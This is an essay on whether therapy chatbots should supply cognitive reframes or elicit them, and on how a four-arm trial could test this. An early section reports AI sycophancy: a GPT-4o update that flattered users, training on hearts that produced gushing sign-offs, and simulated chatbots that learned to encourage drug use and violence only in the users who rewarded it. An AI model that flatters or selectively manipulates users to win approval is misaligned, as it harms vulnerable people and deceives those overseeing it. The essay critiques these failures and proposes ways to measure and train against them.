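OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o whose training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update partly because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

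The company thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. But it says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Users' preference for such replies had made the model more agreeable in training and then made the test results look good, so the test was unlikely to reveal the fault.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can strengthen a preference like this. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of replies, then fit a reward model that predicts their choices. Training makes replies with a higher reward more common. In the idealised version, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

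old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training.

Suppose the nurse says that anyone would have made her error on such a badly run ward. Before training, the chatbot agrees in 30% of its replies and asks her about it in the other 70%. When raters see one reply of each kind, 73% choose the one that agrees. In the standard model of such choices, the reward for agreeing is therefore one point higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73.

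In a simple case where all agreeing replies earn one reward and all questions earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. With β = 1, the odds go from 30:70, or 0.43, to 1.16, so the chatbot agrees 54% of the time. With β = 3, it agrees 90% of the time. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, but the strongly trained chatbot agrees far more consistently than the raters preferred agreement.

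The effect is much smaller if the chatbot almost never agreed before training. Training with β = 1 raises a 1% rate of agreement only to about 2.7%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement than for correction, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Meta chose hearts partly because real users who gave a larger share of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. This is a correlation among users, and the first invented table shows that such correlations can be misleading.

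In a better check, they also trained a model to predict hearts and applied it to ten versions of the chatbot. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received. This compares chatbots with one another, but it only shows that the model could predict hearts. It doesn't show that the versions with more hearts kept more users or helped them more.

The version trained most heavily on heart reactions received 28% more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also led the model to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart when they close a conversation. A therapy chatbot trained this way could learn to write warm goodbyes without getting any better at cognitive restructuring.

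An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which chatbots trained on ratings in therapy-like conversations learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded them for it. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. The users were simulated and the model was small, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it would with real clients.

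Agreement also affects real people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A nurse who is told that her error was entirely the ward's fault may feel better and still not slow down when she charts.

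Ignoring users' ratings would solve only part of the problem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model could become more agreeable even when its training examples had nothing to do with agreement. The effect depended on how sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred replies was compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones. A therapy chatbot therefore needs a direct test for sycophancy, whatever its developers trained it on.

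### Training on clinical fidelity

Developers can instead reward a chatbot for doing what a good therapist does. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which trained raters score a therapist's session for 11 skills. A small language model held short conversations with simulated patients, and a larger model scored the conversations. Training rewarded the small model for high skill scores and penalised it for unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis.

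Two CBT practitioners then rated conversations from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The improvement is large, though from a very low starting point, and it shows that developers have a workable alternative to training on approval.

The reward left out guided discovery, the skill that matters most for whether a reframe comes from the client or the chatbot. Guided discovery includes letting clients reach their own conclusions. Huang and colleagues did not use the scores for it or for one other skill because human raters agreed too little on them. Agreement on guided discovery, corrected for chance, was only 0.23. So a chatbot that helped the nurse find her own reframe could earn the same reward as one that simply told her the reframe,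 if both did equally well on the other nine skills.

The trained model improved on the two omitted skills, so training on the rest doesn't seem to have made it more didactic. But if experts can't agree on a guided discovery score, it is hard to know what a higher one means. Coding who first stated the conclusion might be more reliable, since coders would judge one event instead of the whole conversation.

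Fidelity is also a stand-in. It describes what the therapist does, and a simulated patient can't show whether a real one will be able to respond to a new negative thought a month later. Fidelity is more likely than satisfaction to be related to learning, because clinicians designed the scale to describe competent CBT, but researchers would still have to test that with users.

### What the stand-ins are good for

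Engagement matters because people who leave can't learn anything more from the chatbot. You et al. note that many digital mental health tools have high dropout rates. Suppose questions raise skill by two points among people who stay, supplied reframes raise it by one, and people who leave gain nothing. If 40% stay with the questions and 90% with the supplied reframes, the average gains among everyone who started are 0.8 and 0.9, so the supplied reframes help slightly more. If 60% stay with the questions, the average gain from questions is 1.2, and they help more.

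Developers therefore have good reason to make questions less tiring, even if that means giving some help. But judged by retention alone, supplied reframes would have looked better in both cases. Retention figures are useful here only alongside data on what people learned.

The argument for measuring alliance comes from human therapy. *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (2024) calls a strong relationship fundamental to effective counselling. Clients who trust a therapist may say more and attempt harder tasks. Agreement on tasks seems especially important for a chatbot that asks questions, because the nurse will give short answers if she can't see the point of the questions. If the chatbot explains at the start why it won't just give her the answer, that might improve both the alliance and what she learns.

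The bond is harder to interpret, since a developer can strengthen it by making a chatbot warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when users had stated a belief. The larger increase is relevant to restructuring, because people bring their own beliefs to every session. A study should report bond, tasks and goals separately, as Held did, because a rise in the bond alone may reflect only a warmer tone.

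Low ratings are often more informative than high ones. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong. If many users say that a chatbot's questions made them feel stupid, its developers should fix that even if those users did well on a skill test.

Relief is also worth having for its own sake. A nurse who has to sleep before her next shift may need to feel less guilty more than she needs practice at weighing evidence. If a supplied reframe lets her sleep, a study can measure that benefit directly by asking about her distress and sleep. Researchers should decide before the trial whether they are mainly testing for relief or for skill. Otherwise they could call a chatbot successful for calming people when it was supposed to teach them.

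## Separating the source of a reframe from its content

Suppose a trial tests restructuring skill directly, and users of a chatbot that asks questions do better than users of one that supplies reframes. A developer could act on that result. But it wouldn't show that people learn more because they produced the reframe themselves, since the chatbots differ in several other ways.

In the invented conversations, the nurse ended up with the same two sentences whether she wrote the reframe or was given it, but real users rarely would. If she wrote her own, it might be clumsier than a language model's, or it might deal better with her worry about the earlier slip. She might also spend 15 minutes writing it, compared with two minutes reading a supplied one. The wording, quality, personal fit and time spent all change along with the source, and any of them could explain the difference in skill.

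Differences in content could also hide an effect of the source. If producing a reframe made people ten percentage points more likely to reuse it, but their own reframes were vaguer and the vagueness made reuse ten points less likely, the trial would show no difference in reuse.

Researchers can remove some of this variation by fixing the text in advance. Liu and colleagues gave 389 adults an everyday scenario, such as an unanswered message, and a negative thought about it. Each person read one of four kinds of reply, which a language model had drafted and the researchers had edited to similar lengths. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.29 points after neutral information, 0.58 after sympathy, 0.77 after Socratic questions, and 1.00 after sympathy followed by questions.

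Everyone then wrote a balanced thought, which coders scored from 0 to 3 without knowing which reply the person had read. The average scores followed the same order, from 1.40 after neutral information to 2.34 after sympathy and questions. All the participants wrote their own reframes, so the experiment compares kinds of help, not sources of reframes. They gave their final belief ratings before writing the reframe, so writing it can't have caused the fall in belief. Some people may have answered the questions in their heads, but even a reply with no questions about the evidence lowered belief somewhat.

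### Completing a word and inventing an ending

The experiments that come closest to isolating the source use interpretation training, a computerised method for changing how people habitually interpret ambiguous situations. Participants go through dozens of short scenarios that could turn out well or badly, most or all of which end the way the researchers want. The researchers then test how participants interpret new scenarios.

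*Cognitive bias modification* (Hoppitt, Mathews et al., 2010) compared active and passive versions of this training. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* (Rohrbacher, Blackwell et al., 2014) describes the procedure with a scenario about a caving trip. The passive group read that they had completely lost their way. The active group read the same sentence with "w--" in place of the last word, which they had to complete. Only one word fitted, so both groups ended up with the same meaning.

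The training encouraged threatening interpretations. When participants later imagined new ambiguous scenes, the active group rated its images as more unpleasant than the passive group did. Completing a thought can therefore affect people more than reading it, even when the content is identical. But the experimenters had chosen the ending, as a chatbot does when it asks the nurse to finish its sentence, so the comparison can't show what happens when people come up with the thought themselves.

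A related study suggests that a meaning can affect people who only read it. In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Emotional Effects of Bias Modification*, Hoppitt, Mathews and colleagues had some participants select threatening or harmless meanings of ambiguous words, while others read unambiguous words with equivalent meanings. Both methods made the trained kind of meaning, threatening or harmless, easier to access.

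Rohrbacher's team gave participants more freedom. They randomly assigned 54 people, mostly undergraduates, to three groups of 18 and played them the openings of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, the listener collects some new portrait photographs and is surprised by them. One group then heard and imagined positive endings, such as the pictures being better than expected. Another group invented its own positive endings, imagined them and described them briefly into a microphone. The control group heard no endings.

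| Average | Endings provided | Endings invented | No endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood before training (10 to 50) | 32.8 | 31.1 | 31.9 |
| Positive mood after training | 35.2 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| Positive mood after ten minutes of music | 35.3 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| Change in interpretation score | +0.93 | +0.59 | −0.02 |

Both kinds of training made interpretations significantly more positive, with no significant difference between them. Only the provided endings significantly raised positive mood during training. After everyone had spent ten minutes rating classical music as a filler task, mood no longer differed significantly among the groups. The people who had heard the endings kept their gain, while the others improved a little.

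With 18 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between the two kinds of training only if it was about one standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a smaller one. The result still counts against a large advantage for inventing the endings, which the researchers had expected. They had also expected people to find their own endings more realistic, but this didn't happen either.

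Rohrbacher and colleagues suggest that inventing endings took concentration and interrupted the pleasant imagery. The invented endings may also have been less positive. Participants in both training groups rated the scenarios as about equally pleasant, but nobody independently judged the endings. They propose a follow-up in which one group hears the endings that another group invented, so that both groups get the same content.

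### Ten sessions with worriers

People who worry a lot may gain more from inventing positive endings, because they seldom do so unprompted. Hirsch, Krahé and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Modifying Interpretation Bias on Transdiagnostic Repetitive Negative Thinking* (2020), which studied people with high levels of worry or rumination (going over past events and personal failings). Their analysis covered 161 people who completed at least eight of ten sessions within a month.

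A standard-training group heard 50 scenarios per session, 38 of which ended well. An enhanced-training group heard 40, made up positive endings for half of them, and vividly imagined every ending. A control group heard 50 scenarios with no endings. After the sessions, the enhanced group interpreted ambiguous material about half a standard deviation more positively than the standard group. They also had fewer negative thoughts while trying to focus on their breathing. A month later they scored 0.32 standard deviations lower on a rumination questionnaire, but the groups did not differ significantly in worry, anxiety or depression.

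These results favour people's own endings more than Rohrbacher's did. Hirsch and colleagues point out that their participants invented only half the endings and didn't have to say them aloud, which may have made the task less tiring. But the enhanced group also received training in mental imagery, so the researchers can't tell whether inventing the endings or imagining them caused the difference.

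These experiments suggest that chatbot studies should measure relief and later thinking separately, since coming up with an answer may be less pleasant than receiving one. They also suggest that the benefit may depend on how readily users already think of balanced thoughts, so a mixed sample could hide an advantage among people who rarely do.

Other features of the training don't apply to reframes. Participants were supposed to make each ending positive, whereas a reframe has to take account of the evidence. The scenarios were also imaginary and open-ended. According to *Simply Imagining Sunshine, Lollipops and Rainbows Will Not Budge the Bias*, the training changes interpretation only if the scenario is ambiguous at first. The nurse knows that she put the dose in the wrong chart, and she already has a firm view of what the mistake means about her.

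Hoppitt's finding also concerns training people towards threatening interpretations, so it is weak evidence that working out a kinder thought would make someone feel better. If anything, it is a reason to watch for chatbot questions that lead users to a bleak conclusion, since users could find that conclusion more upsetting if they work it out themselves than if they read it.

### Giving one person's reframe to another

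Rohrbacher's proposed follow-up would use yoked controls, participants who receive exactly what other participants produced or chose. Researchers have often used this method to study how people learn movements. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people practised throwing tennis balls with their weaker hand. Some could ask for video feedback whenever they wanted. Each had a yoked partner who got feedback on the same schedule without asking.

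*Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains the logic of comparing learners who choose the order of their practice with yoked partners, who follow the same order without choosing it. The partners should do equally well if the learners benefit from having chosen a better order, but worse if the choice itself helps.

In a chatbot study, the nurse would write her two-sentence reframe, and the chatbot would later offer it word for word to a partner with a similar old thought. If she used the reframe more often than her partner did, its wording and general quality couldn't be the reason, because both had the same text.

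But yoking can't equalise personal fit. Suppose half of users find evidence about safety checks convincing, and the other half are convinced only by their own record. A reframe of the right kind lowers belief in the old thought by 30 points, and one of the wrong kind lowers it by 10. People who write their own reframes choose the kind that convinces them, so their belief falls by 30. The yoked partners who receive those reframes get the right kind half the time, so their belief falls by 20 on average. The writers come out 10 points ahead even though writing has no effect in this example, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove the gap.

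Matching the partners helps. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* matched students on their pretest scores before giving one student the sequence of problems that another had chosen. A chatbot study could match people on the thought being reframed, how strongly they believe it and how long they have done the job, because a newly qualified nurse can't use a reframe that mentions six years of work without harming a patient.

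The researchers could replace "six years" with a fact from her own record, but they would then be writing part of the reframe. Or they could ask everyone to imagine the same charting error, which would make the facts identical but the thought less personal. Even then, people would differ in which facts they found convincing. Asking both partners how well the reframe fits gives some idea of how much they differ, though writing a reframe may make people more likely to say it fits.

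### A trial with four arms

A trial could recruit adults with a distressing thought about a mistake at work. Each participant would describe the mistake, rate how strongly they believed the thought, and take a skill test. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of four groups, or arms.

| Arm | What the user does in the session |
|---|---|
| Elicit | Answers the chatbot's questions and writes a reframe |
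| Supply | Receives a reframe that the chatbot writes from her description |
| Yoked | Receives a reframe that someone in the elicit arm wrote |
| Practice | Receives a reframe from the chatbot, then restructures a different thought alone |

The chatbots should share as much of their instructions as possible. Terblanche and Brown (2026), in *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots*, built two workplace coaches whose prompts differed in only one section, about 8% of the words. One gave advice and the other asked questions. In surveys after one session, the 158 participants rated the advice-giving coach higher on usefulness, alliance and progress towards their goals. But similar prompts don't ensure similar content, so the ratings can't show whether people valued being told what to do or got better ideas from that coach.

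*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* provides a working model for the elicit arm. Its chatbot opens with a fixed message and asks a planned sequence of questions, adapting their wording to the user's situation. Researchers using this design would still have to check the transcripts for reframes that the chatbot supplied by mistake.

The yoked arm uses reframes from the elicit arm, so its sessions have to come later. To avoid making only one group wait, the researchers could schedule everyone's session a few days after the opening questions and tell nobody their arm until then. Each reframe should go to one partner, with the writer's consent and without names or identifying details.

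Some people in the elicit arm won't find a reframe. If 20 out of 100 fail and the researchers pass only the 80 successful reframes to the yoked arm, that arm will have an unfair advantage. In a strict design, the partners of those 20 people also get no reframe during the session. The researchers can offer them one after the final measurements.

The study also needs to control for session length. Hirsch's team gave its control group a grammar exercise while the others spent several minutes worrying or ruminating as instructed. The supply and yoked arms could do a similar exercise after reading their reframes, so that every session lasts 15 minutes. The exercise shouldn't prompt participants to think about the old thought, because they might start restructuring it themselves. Equal session lengths make a difference between arms easier to explain, but a developer deciding what to release may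 also want to know how people do when the supplied version takes only two minutes.

Expectations can also differ between arms. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), an experiment on essay writing, compared a structured Socratic chatbot with a general tutoring chatbot, both barred from writing the students' answers. It introduced each one as "the chatbot" and didn't tell students that it was comparing two approaches. The therapy trial could do the same by using identical words to introduce reframes in the supply and yoked arms. The consent form could explain that some reframes come from a model and some from other people.

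The four arms allow six comparisons.

| Arms compared | Explanation tested |
|---|---|
| Elicit and supply | Whether one approach works better overall, for any reason |
| Elicit and yoked | Whether producing a reframe helps beyond having its words, apart from differences in fit |
| Supply and yoked | Whether a reframe written for the user helps more than one written by somebody else for themselves |
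| Supply and practice | Whether practising alone adds anything to a supplied reframe |
| Elicit and practice | Whether answering questions about the old thought works better than practising on another one |
| Yoked and practice | Little by itself, because both the reframe and the amount of practice differ |

The comparisons are most informative together. These averages are invented. They represent results from a test a month later, with the chatbot switched off, and reports of how often people used their reframe when the old thought returned.

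| | Elicit | Supply | Yoked | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill alone (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Reuse rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

People in the elicit arm have more skill than their yoked partners, who received the same words. People in the practice arm do just as well as those in the elicit arm, so restructuring a thought seems to teach the skill even if it isn't the thought that brought them to the chatbot. A developer could offer a reframe for relief, then an exercise to teach the skill.

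The reuse rates have a different explanation. People in the elicit arm again reuse their reframes more often than people in the yoked arm, but people in the supply arm reuse theirs as often as the elicit arm does, without having written them. The most likely reason is that people use a reframe that fits their own situation, whoever wrote it. Without a supply arm, the difference between the elicit and yoked arms could have been mistaken for an effect of writing the reframe oneself.

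### When to measure, and how many people

Researchers should take measurements at the end of the session, after a week and after a month. They can first ask about distress, ownership and belief in the old thought. After a week, they can add recall, reuse and the first skill test without the chatbot, and after a month they can repeat all the measures. The follow-ups also show how much of the initial change in belief has lasted.

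A follow-up after a month can detect effects that were missing earlier. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the two training groups combined did not have significantly lower anxiety and depression than the control group when the sessions ended, but they did a month later. Menzel and colleagues wanted to know whether their break-up chatbot had altered the emotional memory itself or only helped people reinterpret it, and they suggest follow-ups at three and six months to look for lasting change.

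The number of people needed in each arm depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.3, the result is 15.68 / 0.09, or about 175. If a third of participants drop out, the researchers need to start with 175 / (2/3), or about 260, in each arm and just over 1,000 in all. The extra recruits replace lost numbers, but they can't correct the bias that arises if different kinds of people leave each arm.

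Adjusting for a baseline score reduces the required sample size. If baseline and follow-up scores correlate at 0.4, as Hirsch's team assumed in its own calculation, the requirement falls from 175 to 147 (175 × (1 − 0.4²)), and the researchers would need to recruit about 220 people per arm. This adjustment works for skill, which participants can demonstrate before the session, but not for reuse of a reframe, which has no baseline because the reframe doesn't exist yet.

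Even 0.3 may be optimistic for the comparison between the elicit and yoked arms. McKay and colleagues combined 52 results from experiments on movement, with 2,061 participants. People who controlled part of their practice seemed to learn more than their yoked partners by 0.44 standard deviations, but only the published results showed a benefit. Correcting for selective reporting reduced the estimate to 0.107, and several large experiments with analyses planned in advance found no benefit. A later meta-analysis, *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning*, also found signs of publication bias.

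Composing a reframe takes more thought than choosing when to see a video of one's throw, so its effect could be larger. But detecting a difference of 0.107 would take almost 1,400 people per arm. If a trial with 175 people per arm found no significant difference, its report should give the range of differences that remain plausible and shouldn't conclude that the source has no effect.

### Why mediation analysis can't settle the cause

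*Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (2011) points out that randomised trials are designed to estimate the effects of treatments, not how those effects come about. So if people in the elicit arm feel more ownership of their reframes and use them more often than people in the supply arm, these results don't by themselves show that ownership led to the extra use.

Researchers could use mediation analysis to estimate how much a chatbot affects reuse through ownership. They would multiply the chatbot's effect on ownership by the association between ownership and reuse, as Menzel's team did with insights. But random assignment justifies a causal interpretation only of the chatbot's effect on ownership, not of the association between ownership and reuse.

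Personal fit could explain the whole association between ownership and use. Consider an invented example in which ownership has no effect. In the elicit arm, 80% of people have a reframe that fits them well, compared with 40% in the supply arm. Everyone with a good fit feels ownership and uses the reframe 60% of the time, while everyone else feels no ownership and uses it 20% of the time.

The average reuse rates are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 in the elicit arm and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 in the supply arm, a difference of 0.16. The elicit chatbot raises the share of people who feel ownership by 0.4, and the reuse rate is 0.4 higher among people who feel ownership than among those who don't. Multiplying these two effects also gives 0.16, so a mediation analysis would attribute the entire difference to ownership, although fit caused all of it. The same could happen with belief in the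 reframe.

Measuring fit and adjusting for it may not solve the problem. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) explains that the standard assumption rules out anything that the treatment changes and that then affects both the mediator and the outcome, even if researchers have measured it. Fit is such an influence here. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) says that researchers cannot check the assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment, and recommends a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

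Another approach uses a characteristic that people had before the trial, such as enjoying writing. If the elicit chatbot increases ownership much more for people who enjoy writing than for others, researchers could check whether it also increases reuse more for them. This works only if ownership has the same effect on reuse in both groups, and if enjoying writing doesn't alter the chatbot's other effects. Those assumptions are also hard to check.

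Hirsch's results show why a large mediated percentage calls for caution. More positive interpretations after training statistically accounted for 58% of the effect on depression a month later when interpretation was measured by one test, and 93% when measured by another. The enhanced group scored higher than the standard group on both tests, so if interpretation mattered that much, it should also have become less depressed. The study found no significant difference in depression between the two groups, though it could have missed a small one. Changing the supposed cause and checking whether the outcome changes is a harder test than mediation analysis, and here the result was disappointing. A study could test ownership in the same way by wording the reframes it supplies in the user's own style.

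### One primary outcome, chosen in advance

The trial's five measures (belief, ownership, recall, reuse and skill), two follow-ups and six pairs of arms give 60 comparisons. If the arms didn't differ, about three comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. Researchers who chose what to emphasise after seeing the results could report a success for either chatbot.

McKay and colleagues found papers that published enough data to calculate an effect only for the one measure with a significant result. To avoid favouring such measures, they ranked the possible outcomes in advance and took the highest-ranked one from each experiment. They left out an experiment if the data for that outcome were missing and the experimenters couldn't supply them.

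A chatbot trial should similarly register one primary outcome before recruitment starts, naming the measure, the time and the two arms. The skill score at one month, compared between the elicit and yoked arms, would be a good choice for testing whether producing a reframe teaches people to restructure thoughts. Everyone answers the same new scenarios without the chatbot, so an advantage in how well the reframe fits the person should affect this score less than it would affect belief or reuse. If the elicit arm does better, the practice arm can help show whether people had to work on their own old thought to gain the skill.
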